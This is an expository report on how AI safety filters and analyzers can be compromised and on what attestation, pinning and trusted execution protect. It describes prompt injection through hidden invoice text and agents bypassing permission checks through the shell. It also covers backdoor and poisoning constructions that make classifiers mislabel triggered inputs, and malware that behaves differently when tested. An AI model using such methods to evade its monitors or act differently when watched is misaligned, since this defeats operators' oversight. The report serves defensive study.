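# Compromised safety filters and analyzers: what deployment integrity, attestation and independent checking can protect

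## Filters, analyzers, contracts and binding

AI systems that read outside material or act for a user often rely on separate safety components to block, alter or label content before it can do harm. An operator can verify that the approved component is in place, unaltered and running, but the component can still let through content it is meant to stop.

A *filter* passes, blocks or alters content on its way into or out of an AI system. An *analyzer* labels or judges content or actions, and other components act on its finding. The same language model can serve in either role, but a filter must be able to change the content, while an analyzer only has to return a label. Any good or harm an analyzer does comes through the components that use its label.

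Each component has a *contract* that states what it may assume about its input and what it must guarantee about its output and effects. A component breaks its contract when the assumptions hold but a guarantee fails. If an assumption is false, harm can follow without a breach. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment recorded as within budget. The record can be correct even if the service on the other end charged extra fees that the record did not cover.

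A *binding* is the recorded assignment of one component to one place in the system, under one contract. The record itself needs protection because an attacker who can rewrite the contract doesn't need to alter the component. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026), a study of a gate that decides which tools an AI agent may see, distinguishes this attack from one in which the declared contract is unchanged but the tool's actual effect differs from it. A signed copy of the original contract exposes the rewriting but does not directly show what the tool does when it runs.

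*Deployment integrity* means that the approved components run unaltered, in their approved configuration and places, with no way to bypass them. Operators can support a claim of deployment integrity with *attestation*, a signed statement of what code and configuration a machine has loaded, which a remote party can check. The *trusted computing base* (TCB) is the set of all parts whose compromise can defeat a security guarantee. "Trusted" here means that the guarantee depends on the part, whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on it.

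### An agent that handles invoices

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that reads invoices from a mailbox, prepares payments and writes to suppliers. Strangers can send documents to that mailbox, and a document can contain text meant for the agent. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, describe a research paper with instructions in white type on a white background. A person can't see these instructions, but the language model reads them along with everything else and cannot reliably tell them from its user's.

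The company therefore adds an analyzer, which labels each incoming document "trusted" or "untrusted", and a filter, which removes account numbers from outgoing mail. A payment rule, written in ordinary code, pays an invoice at once if it is labeled trusted and holds it for a clerk if it is labeled untrusted. The contracts for the analyzer and the filter might read like this.

| | Invoice analyzer | Mail filter |
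|---|---|---|
| May assume | It receives the complete document, in the form in which the agent will read it. The mail server has verified the sender. The list of approved suppliers is current. | Every outgoing message reaches it in final form, with attachments decoded, before the mail server sends it. |
| Must guarantee | Every document gets one label. "Trusted" means that the sender is on the list and that the text contains no instructions to the agent. Of the documents that fail this test, at most 1 in 100 get the label "trusted". The analyzer has no other effect: it does not change, store or send the document. | No account number remains in the message that it passes on. The rest of the message stays as it was. The filter keeps no copy and sends nothing anywhere else. |

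The figure of 1 in 100 is invented, but the contract needs a figure of this kind. No analyzer of free text gets every case right, so an achievable contract must allow a *miss rate*, the share of harmful cases that the component lets through. The clauses about other effects are easy to leave out but important, because the mail filter sees every account number before removing it.

Bhattarai and Vu propose rules similar to the payment rule. One prevents the agent from reading confidential material without user confirmation when the latest input is labeled UNTRUSTED. Because the rule is fixed code outside the model, persuasive text cannot override it. But the rule relies on the label being correct. If a forged invoice is labeled "trusted", the payment rule will pay the forger even though its code is working as intended.

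### Four ways to pay a forged invoice

Suppose a forged invoice arrives with a new account number and a hidden instruction to pay promptly, and the payment goes through. Four different failures could have caused this.

The first possibility is *bypass*, in which the agent calls the bank's interface from its own script and the payment rule never reads a label. Such paths are common in practice. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found access checks inside individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refuses succeeds through the command shell. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists a similar path, a helper interface that avoids the gate every other call must use.

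In *replacement*, someone with access to the server installs a different build of the analyzer, or the same build with a different threshold, and the new version labels the invoice "trusted". Attestation works best against this kind of failure. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a platform, Omega, that uses attestation to detect altered system images and to confirm that agents and users are running the intended models.

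In an *honest error*, the approved analyzer reads the invoice and misjudges it, perhaps because the hidden instruction has unfamiliar wording. *Context-to-Execution Integrity* also lists this as a residual risk, because a validator can be too weak for its task even when the gate consults it every time. The error still counts as honest if the forger searched for wording that the analyzer would miss, because the forger controls only the input and not the analyzer.

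*Compromise in place* means that an adversary controls the approved analyzer, running where it is supposed to run, and makes it label the invoice "trusted". The worry predates AI agents. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) warned of a "trap door" in security software or the system beneath it, which a malicious user could activate to suspend the controls. An adversary may also get in later, while the software is running. *Airlock* (2026), a design for confining rogue agents, notes explicitly that attestation does not prove that the software it measured remains uncompromised.

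Bypass and replacement violate deployment integrity by definition, so an operator can look for them by checking how the components are connected and what code is installed. Honest error does not violate deployment integrity, and neither does a trap door that was already in the analyzer when the company approved it. An intrusion into the running analyzer may go undetected by every routine check.

That makes honest error and compromise in place hard to tell apart. Both put the same wrong label on a single forged invoice, but under compromise an adversary chooses which cases are mislabeled. An uncompromised analyzer with a miss rate of 1 in 100 lets through roughly one in a hundred forgeries of the kind the company tested it on, and the company can plan for that. A compromised analyzer can label ten thousand test documents correctly and then miss one forgery, for a very large sum, on a day the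 adversary chooses. The measured miss rate puts no limit on such targeted misses. The subject here is compromise in place, and the other three failures come in where they bear on it.

### Why a safety component belongs to the trusted computing base

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them would write and run their own programs and one of them might be hostile. Anderson's study proposed the *reference monitor*, the principle that every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program must pass a check against a list of authorized references. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker could change it. It must always be invoked. And it must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured", because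 without them nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

The study then applied these conditions to GCOS III, an operating system of the time. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended that check for most of the operating system's work on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would bring the mechanism to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis.

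Anderson states the general rule behind that reply. If the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two conditions themselves. Anderson does not use the term TCB in this argument, but the reasoning applies quite directly to the invoice analyzer. The payment rule constrains the agent, but nothing constrains the analyzer's label. An adversary who controls the analyzer can therefore decide which invoices the company pays without review, and does not need to change the payment rule to do so. This puts the analyzer in the TCB, even if nobody designated it as part of the TCB.

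Recent formal work also shifts trust from the agent to the monitor. In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove that an agent whose effects all pass through a monitor stays within its contract. Their proof assumes nothing about the agent, which may be backdoored or under an attacker's influence, but it does assume that the monitor is correct and uncompromised.

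*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating layer for AI agents that routes an agent's traffic with models, tools and storage through a security kernel, which acts as the monitor. Most of the kernel's checks are fixed rules, but two are classifiers built on language models. The "semantic firewall" checks whether incoming content is an attempt to manipulate the agent, so it is a filter in this report's terms. The "LLM validator" is an analyzer that checks whether a proposed action fits the user's goal. It runs only when the fixed rules refer a doubtful case to it.

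Zou and colleagues give two accounts of their TCB. Their threat model lists an identity registry, the local kernel, three adapters, the part of the host operating system that enforces limits on processes, and the cryptography. It doesn't name either classifier. In their discussion of limitations, they place both classifiers inside the TCB because the classifiers' decisions directly affect what content reaches the agent and which actions it may take. They also concede that the TCB is large and that nobody has yet minimized it. The two accounts may be compatible, since the kernel hosts the security modules. But the longer list follows from the definition of a TCB, and someone who read only the threat model could easily miss that the guarantee rests partly on two language models. They add that the robustness of these classifiers under attack is still unknown for this kind of work.

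Bhattarai and Vu instead keep language models out of the TCB altogether. Their TCB contains a parser, a policy engine, a labeler with its flow checker, tool adapters and a log. The labeler does not need a model because it determines a document's provenance from the channel it arrived through, not its content. The part of the invoice analyzer that looks up the sender could work this way, but the part that looks for hidden instructions has to read the text. If the company drops that second part, a supplier will still count as trusted after an attacker takes over its mailbox.

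### Which conditions a language-model classifier fails

A classifier can satisfy the condition that it is always invoked. This depends on how the operator connects the system, and a language model is no harder to put in the path than a short program. Zou and colleagues therefore treat whoever deploys the system as responsible for ensuring that there are no other paths.

It is less clear whether a classifier can be tamper-proof. An operator can protect its code and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) about as well as any other software, but the text it reads may still steer its decisions. Anderson's mechanism also took requests from hostile programs, but it compared them with a table, and no request could add an entry to that table. A language model has no such separation between the material it judges and the instructions it follows. Li and colleagues found that a model-based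 permission monitor in one of their experiments receives text controlled by the agent it supervises. Protecting a classifier's code and weights therefore meets the tamper-proofing requirement only partly, at best.

It clearly fails the last condition, that the mechanism be small enough for complete analysis. GCOS III was too big at 300,000 instructions, and a modest language model has billions of weights. Verification also needs an exact statement of the right answer, and nobody has one for "harmful" or "contains instructions to the agent". In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) report that standard verification methods do not scale to modern language models, and they took on a much easier problem. They trained three classifiers of toxic text, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and examined only the last step of each, where the model has turned a text into a list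 of numbers *x* and computes a score from the weighted sum *w·x + b*. They drew boxes around the points that 10,000 known harmful texts produce and checked whether every point in a box scores above the threshold for "harmful".

Because the score always rises with the sum, one corner of the box settles the question. For each coordinate *i*, with weight *wᵢ* and range from *lᵢ* to *uᵢ*, one takes the end of the range that pulls the sum down:

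*z*ₘᵢₙ = Σ min(*wᵢlᵢ*, *wᵢuᵢ*) + *b*

If this lowest sum gives a score above the threshold, the whole box is safe. The score was not above the threshold for any of the three classifiers in any configuration, so each box contained points that the classifier would pass as harmless.

This is weaker than a list of working attacks. The method cannot turn such a point back into a text, some points in a box may correspond to no text, and for the Llama classifier a single box captured only 23% of the harmful examples held back for testing. It is still fairly strong evidence that these classifiers don't meet Anderson's condition, because the proof fails even after the researchers have reduced the problem to the final step of the computation. The remaining option is testing by attack, which, as Kezins and colleagues point out, shows only that the attacks someone tried did not work. Anderson made the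 same point about the "tiger teams" who tried to break into commercial systems, including some that were supposed to have had security controls added. If a team failed, the security of the system was still unknown.

The mail filter might do better. If account numbers have a fixed format, a few lines of code can find and delete them, and a reviewer can check those lines completely. The guarantee is narrower, though, because the code would miss a number spelled out in words. Removing the model also doesn't rule out tampering or evasion. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' tool calls that makes its decisions without a model. By the paper's own account, the monitor is only partly tamper-proof, and an adversary can get around the pattern matcher at its core.

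Anderson's fallback for software that nobody could certify was to control who wrote it. The study called for putting security functions in one or a few modules and having people with full clearance write them in a secure environment. A company that builds its invoice analyzer on a downloaded language model has no such assurance about the people who trained the model or the data they used.

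## How a component in its proper place comes to break its contract

A company that relies on a safety component also relies on the people who built it, the channel that delivers its updates, the machine it runs on and any outside service it consults. An adversary who controls one of these can make the component break its contract without moving it or opening a path around it. The adversary's first opportunity comes before the company has installed anything.

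### A compromised component wins approval

A dishonest supplier can build a *backdoor* into a model, and an outsider can plant one by *poisoning* the training data, which means adding examples that teach the model a hidden rule. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a *trigger*, such as a particular word or style of writing, and then it gives the answer the adversary chose. For example, a backdoored invoice analyzer would catch ordinary forgeries but label those that carry the trigger "trusted".

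The obvious defense is an acceptance test. Suppose the company draws 10,000 forged invoices at random from a large collection and the analyzer catches every one. If the true miss rate is *p* and the draws are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/10,000 = 0.03%

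That is far better than the 1 in 100 that the analyzer's contract allows. But the bound applies only to forgeries sampled in the same way as those in the test, and a forger who knows the trigger does not choose at random. If one forgery in a million contains the trigger by chance, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. The company would need roughly three million tests for a 95% chance, and the single miss would then look like an unintentional error. If the trigger is a string that nobody else would write, random testing will practically never find it.

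*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy check on held-out applications. But the firm knows how to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits, such as those at the end of the requested amount, and can sell this knowledge to applicants.

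### Undetectable backdoors

To determine whether the bank could find the backdoor with a cleverer test, Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier *h*, with a dishonest one, which produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take an input *x* and quickly compute a nearby input *x′* that *h̃* classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell *h̃* from *h*. As is usual in cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

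"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two theorems, which differ in what the examiner is allowed to see. In one, the examiner can only submit inputs and read outputs. Any training procedure can then be given an undetectable backdoor, provided that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, an assumption behind most of cryptography). The dishonest trainer adds a routine that reads part of each input as a digital signature on the rest and overrides the classifier whenever the signature is valid. Only the holder of the secret key can produce valid signatures, so nobody else can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone else create new ones, because old signatures can't be used to forge new ones.

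An examiner who can read the model's weights might notice the extra routine, since the construction makes no effort to hide it. The other theorem deals with this stronger examiner but covers a much narrower family of models, networks with a single hidden layer of random features:

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ*·*x* + *bᵢ*)) )

Honest training draws the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and fits only the weights *wᵢ* to the data. The dishonest trainer follows the same procedure with the same data but tampers with the random draw. The altered numbers have a hidden pattern, so that adding one secret vector to an input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the classification. Detecting the pattern would require solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If these problems are hard, no efficient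 test can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights and the training data. However, this backdoor is easier to copy, because anyone who compares one altered input with its original can work out the secret vector.

The second theorem does not carry over directly to the language models that companies download. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the theorem needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which defines what clean weights look like. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the backdoor in the lattice-based construction is weak, because an efficient attacker without the key can find more powerful adversarial inputs than the key provides. The dishonest trainer therefore gains little by planting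 it.

Bogdanov and colleagues then fix much of this for deeper networks. Someone with their key can change any input substantially while barely changing the network's output. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no one without the key can do nearly as well using a feasible amount of computation. An attacker could use such inputs to get false negatives from a classifier. The honest and backdoored weights are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power would not reliably tell them apart. The proof requires a first layer that is a fixed random matrix compressing the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a bounded range. Standard language models have no such first layer. Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to language models in 2024, using a technique called indistinguishability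 obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider those constructions far from practical.

No one has yet proved whether a practical backdoor can be undetectable to a company that holds its analyzer's weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a partial answer in the defender's favor, for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the trigger rule, a defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to recover the rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that no efficient procedure can learn.

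Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the poisoned models followed it with 86 to 94% accuracy and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93%. When it depended on all 16 positions with secret random weights, the poisoned models and the defender's models both stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

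The proof assumes that the defender has representative, correctly labeled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs. Kaneko states that access to the weights does not by itself provide these examples, and that they usually come from attack exercises and the analysis of past incidents. For the invoice analyzer, the company might get the best examples only after it has paid a few forged invoices. The result also does not cover a supplier who writes the backdoor directly into the weights, so it is more reassuring about a stranger who contaminates a public dataset than about a dishonest supplier.

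Another option is to remove a backdoor without looking for it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the majority result. An adversary who has corrupted the answer for one particular *x* and *y* gains nothing, because the user never submits that pair directly.

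They prove that similar methods work for machine-learning models when the correct labels lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with a suitably simple structure. This condition applies to the correct labels and requires no trust in the model. Addition meets it because anyone can rebuild the answer to a sum from the answers to random sums. Nobody knows how to rebuild the answer to "does this invoice contain instructions to the agent?" from the labels of random other invoices, so these methods do not yet help with an analyzer of free text.

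### How often defenders recover a planted trigger

Most real attackers would probably settle for a cruder backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how well a defender can find one. They fine-tuned six open language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, into about 800 backdoored versions. Some of these closely resemble a compromised analyzer. They must label messages "safe" or "unsafe", and the trigger makes them label harmful messages "safe".

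This kind of backdoor was easy to implant in most of the six base models. In the strongest version for each, four models labeled harmful prompts safe in 96 to 100% of cases when the trigger was present, a fifth did so in 70%, and Llama-3.1-8B in only 15%. Without the trigger, the same six models did so in 0 to 14% of cases.

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender the model's weights and a description of the bad behavior to look for, but no training data, no clean model for comparison and no hint about the trigger. The simplest search, which worked best, inserted each of about 24,000 candidate tokens (words or fragments of words) into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behavior. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Methods that used the model's gradients to guide the search never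 recovered the trigger, but found other strings that broke the model's safety behavior.

These numbers are too favorable to the defender because the researchers always included the planted trigger among the candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger. The ranking therefore measures how often a defender would recognize the trigger after trying it, but not how likely the defender is to try it. A real defender might have to guess a phrase of several words, or a writing style. Hughes and colleagues regard triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation as more dangerous than the ones they tested.

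Even with this help, results for the safety classifiers were mixed. On the smallest and largest Llama models and on Gemma-3-12B, the trigger changed the label on 83 to 100% of unsafe prompts to "safe", and matched clean models showed no comparable outlier. On Qwen3-4B, however, 97% of random candidates also flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. On OLMo-3-7B, the trigger ranked 23rd, behind unrelated tokens. A company could still reject both classifiers without knowing the trigger, because a classifier that almost any stray word can fool is unfit for use. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about models that are broadly easy to manipulate.

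They could also separate many false leads from real triggers by measuring how strongly a candidate trigger weakens the link between the model's weights and the behavior in question. They describe this measure for refusals and for the sentiment of replies, so it's unclear how much it would help with safety labels. General capability tests were of little use for detecting the backdoors, because average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those of matched clean models. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, where scores moved by up to 10% in models whose backdoors changed the sentiment of their replies.

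### An update brings in a malicious version

Even if the company approves a sound analyzer, the next update replaces the program it tested. Updates usually come through a channel whose contents the company's systems accept automatically, so an adversary who controls that channel can compromise the analyzer without any other access to the company.

The March 2026 incident began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities in software. Developers run it in *build pipelines*, the automated steps that turn source code into a release. Trivy fits the definition of an analyzer because it labels software and the pipeline can stop a release based on that label. The maintainers of LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications send requests to language models from different providers, used Trivy in their own pipeline.

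Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the advisory from the company that maintains Trivy, traces the attack to late February, when the attackers exploited a configuration mistake and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but some old ones remained valid. On March 19, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers used this remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the package that runs Trivy inside pipelines on GitHub. A version tag is a name attached to a particular state of the code, and someone with the right credentials can attach it to different code. The attackers also published a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

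Pipelines that requested the same version of trivy-action as the day before received malicious code. The attackers had copied the author names, dates and messages of the original changes, and GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. Aqua Security suspects that the attackers published immutable releases after moving the tags, which would have locked the malicious code in place. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours and the altered trivy-action for about twelve.

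The substituted script collected passwords, keys and access tokens, sent them to the attackers and then ran the real scan. The scan produced its usual output, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

Five days later, on March 24 at 10:39 UTC, two malicious releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, went live on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers write that they believe the compromise originated in the Trivy scan in their pipeline, but that the investigation is still open. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, reproduces a Python community advisory that states as fact that the compromised Trivy exposed an access token, which led to the malicious uploads.

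Initial evidence suggests that the attackers uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's official release process. The maintainers found no malicious code in the main branch of their public source repository, so a user who reviewed the source before installing the package would have found nothing wrong. The packages searched for many kinds of credentials and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's.

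Even in forty minutes, the package could have reached many systems, because software often installs packages automatically. LiteLLM's warning covers projects that installed the package indirectly, through an agent framework or another tool. It also covers anyone who installed or upgraded it up to 16:00 UTC that day, several hours after the reported quarantine.

Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the gateway and the software it needs, were unaffected because the maintainers had *pinned* its dependencies to exact versions and the image did not use the two malicious packages. Pinning a version tag would not have protected users of trivy-action, because the attackers changed the code behind existing tags. Those users had to pin to a cryptographic hash of the code itself. Aqua Security's commercial version of Trivy was unaffected because it lags behind the open-source version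 and takes in changes only after a security review. That delay can also hold back urgent fixes.

The incident involved stolen credentials. Neither Aqua Security nor LiteLLM reports that the attackers altered a scan result or a safety verdict. Trivy broke the clause of its contract that forbids other effects, as the mail filter would if it sent a copy of every account number to a stranger, but its scan results were apparently as good as before. The case is therefore direct evidence that a security component can harm its operator while running where it should and appearing to do its job. It is only indirect evidence about false labels, but an attacker who can replace the script that starts a scan can also change what the scan reports.

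### An adversary takes over a running component

An intruder can also gain control after an approved version has started. An analyzer is exposed to this because its job is to open material from strangers. If the code that unpacks an invoice has a security flaw, a specially prepared invoice could give its sender control of the analyzer, with no supplier or update involved.

The malware of March 2026 arrived through updates, but it also shows what an adversary can do with a foothold on a running machine. On developers' computers, the malicious Trivy program installed a second program that restarted automatically and regularly checked an internet address for new instructions. When analysts first looked, on March 20, the address led to a joke video. By March 22 it was delivering a working attack program. An inspection on March 20 would therefore have shown very little about what the malware would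 do two days later. The advisory that Schaumann reproduces describes a similar mechanism in the LiteLLM packages.

The malicious Trivy program installed this extra part only if it detected that it was running outside GitHub's automated build system. A company that tested the new release in that system would have missed the behavior, however many tests it ran. A compromised analyzer could distinguish testing from real use in the same way, for instance by checking whether it is connected to the payment system.

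An intruder can also return after the malicious software is removed. Aqua Security reports that the attackers returned on March 22, three days after the team removed the malicious releases, and published two more malicious Trivy images. If the company finds that an intruder has controlled its invoice analyzer, reinstalling the approved version is not enough while the intruder still has a valid password or token.

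### A remote service returns false answers

Many analyzers send the text to a language model on another company's machines and pass on its answer. An adversary who controls that model can make it label a forged invoice "trusted", and the analyzer will deliver the false label to the payment rule even though its own code is running exactly as approved.

Whether the analyzer has then broken its contract depends on how the company drew the boundary. If the contract treats the hosted model as part of the analyzer, the analyzer has broken it. If the contract lets the local program assume that the provider's answers are correct, the program has kept its contract and the assumption has failed. The company pays the forger in both cases, so the provider belongs to the TCB.

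Kaneko's analysis excludes backdoors that rely on an outside service and treats controlling network connections as the defense against them. An operator can block connections to services the analyzer doesn't need, but not to the hosted model, because every verdict depends on it.

Acceptance tests are also less useful here than for a model that the company runs itself. The provider, or an intruder in the provider's systems, can change the model between requests, so a test result applies only to the model that was tested. The company also usually sees only the model's outputs, and under that condition the signature-based backdoor of 2022 is possible for any classifier.

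## What deployment integrity and attestation establish

An acceptance test's results apply to next month's invoices only if the same copy of the analyzer reads them with the same settings. Deployment integrity ensures this, and attestation lets someone check it without inspecting the machine.

### The tested component and the one in service

ZKMLOps, the auditing framework in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), lets a bank prove to an auditor that its approved credit model computed a particular score, without revealing the model. Each proof refers to a hash of that model's files. A dishonest bank could keep producing valid proofs about those files while using a different model to score its customers, a problem the paper calls the *deployment integrity gap*.

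The bank's proof shows that the files produce this score for this application, but not that the same files are running in production. To establish that, Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest attestation of the running service, signed logs of the files it loads, or a chain of hashes covering every answer it serves. An acceptance test of the invoice analyzer has the same limit, because it measures the miss rate of the files tested without showing whether those files are running in production.

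Outsiders can rarely tell today whether a deployed model is the one that was evaluated. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviews the public documentation of 13 providers (7 model developers and 6 hosting companies). None gave readers enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system in service. Making that connection requires a version number for the evaluated model, a matching identifier from the live service and a clear account of which changes require a new evaluation. This finding is about documentation, so the providers may well be serving the models they tested. But the paper also reports that DeepSeek V3 behaved differently at different access points, and the cause could not be determined without those identifiers.

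The system can also change while the model's training targets stay the same. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes an example from June 2026. Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its Fable model that a classifier would look for requests related to frontier language-model development, and the system would silently give worse answers to them. The methods could include modifying prompts and adjusting the model's internal computation. After public criticism, Anthropic switched to visibly handing such requests to another model. Checking which model is running therefore also has to include checking the prompts, classifiers and other software around it.

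### From a signed release to one response

Before releasing the software, the publisher computes a cryptographic *hash* of the files, a short value that nobody can feasibly reproduce with different files, and signs it with a private key. The company checks the signature with the matching public key. This catches alterations on a download server or in transit, but anything signed with the private key passes, including a malicious update from an intruder who stole the key.

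Pinning to a hash is stricter, and would have protected users of trivy-action in March 2026. The installer accepts only the exact release the company tested and rejects even a genuine newer version. The pin has to cover every file that can affect the label, so for the invoice analyzer it should include the model weights, the prompt and the threshold as well as the program. Scaramuzza and colleagues compute *H(M)* over a similar bundle, and any recalibration invalidates all earlier proofs. They rely on signing and a software bill of materials, a list of everything a program contains, to secure the proving software.

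Pinning controls what the installer accepts, but an administrator can still replace a file afterward. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) helps at the next step, when the machine loads the program. A TEE is a region of memory and processing that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. As the TEE loads code and configuration, it computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of what it has loaded. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), this is typically a hash chain. In its simplest form, the TEE combines the previous result with each new component *cᵢ*:

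*mᵢ* = Hash(*mᵢ*₋₁, *cᵢ*)

The final value depends on all the components and the order in which they load. If someone replaces the analyzer or changes a threshold inside the measured bundle, the value no longer matches the expected value. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a complementary device, the trusted platform module, which records how the host machine started up and how it is configured.

A dishonest administrator could report the expected measurement. The TEE therefore signs the measurement with a key the administrator cannot extract, and a chain of certificates links this key to the chip maker or cloud provider. This attestation lets a verifier detect a forged report or an imitation running on an ordinary server. Login credentials don't provide this protection because, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out, an AI agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised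 model.

The *verifier*, the party that relies on the attestation, then compares the measurement with an expected value. A mismatch reveals the wrong program or configuration. If the program is open source and the same source always produces the same program file, the verifier can compute the expected value from the source code. Otherwise, it must rely on the supplier's value. The list of accepted values also needs to stay up to date, because an attacker can reinstall an old version that is still on it and exploit a flaw that the supplier has since fixed.

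Something has to depend on the result of the comparison. For example, the company can store the analyzer's password for the supplier database in a separate service that releases it only if the comparison succeeds. A substitute analyzer would then start without the password.

An attacker might record a valid attestation, replace the analyzer and then present the old attestation. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, a *nonce*, with each request, and the TEE includes it in the signed attestation. An old attestation will then have the wrong nonce.

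But even a fresh attestation may describe only the program and not what it did with a particular invoice. An attacker on the network could leave the analyzer alone and change its label on the way to the payment rule. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, prevent this by having the measured program compute

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*)

from the input *x* and the response *r*. The TEE includes *d* in the signed document, and the verifier recomputes it from the input it sent and the response it received. If someone has changed either one, the hashes differ. The verifier can trust *d* because the code that computes it is part of the measured program.

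Jin and colleagues also allow *d* = Hash(*r*) when the link to the input is unnecessary, and the chatbot version of their system leaves *x* out. A paragraph of advice may make sense without the question, but an invoice analyzer's response is a single word. An attestation that covers only "trusted" would fit any invoice, so a forger could get one for a harmless document and attach it to a forgery.

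Even with *x* included, if the document contains no nonce, an attacker could reuse an old "trusted" label for the same invoice after the company has removed the supplier from its approved list. Computing *d* = Hash(*n*, *x*, *r*), where *n* is the nonce, ties the label to one invoice and one request.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues designed their system for users who do not trust the developer operating an online AI agent. The developer claims that the agent runs behind a public *guardrail* (here, a filter or analyzer), but might skip or weaken it. Users cannot inspect the whole system themselves because the developer wants to keep the agent's prompts secret.

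The solution splits the software into a private agent and a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its configuration. The TEE loads and measures the wrapper, which then takes the agent as a secret input and controls the agent's communication. Because the measurement covers only the wrapper, users can calculate the expected measurement from public code without seeing the agent.

For this to work, the agent must be unable to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues implemented the system with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. The wrapper starts a small server inside the TEE and makes it the agent's only configured route to a language model. This server intercepts the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs and applies the guardrail to them. The measured software includes the startup script that sets up these connections, so a developer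 who added a second route to the script would change the measurement.

They tried the system with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which classifies unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web. They also deployed the agent on the messaging service Telegram, where users could request an attestation during a conversation. The wrapper attaches the signed document to the reply, so the language model never has to reproduce it.

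The researchers then simulated three attacks. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they changed a random byte of the attestation, the signature was invalid in all 100 trials. When they changed the response after the TEE had signed the attestation, the hash failed to match in all 100 trials.

Perfect detection is unsurprising here, because any change to the data should make an exact cryptographic check fail. The trials mainly show that Jin and colleagues connected the checks correctly. The trials did not test resistance to attacks on the TEE hardware, and Jin and colleagues warn against treating a valid proof as proof of safety.

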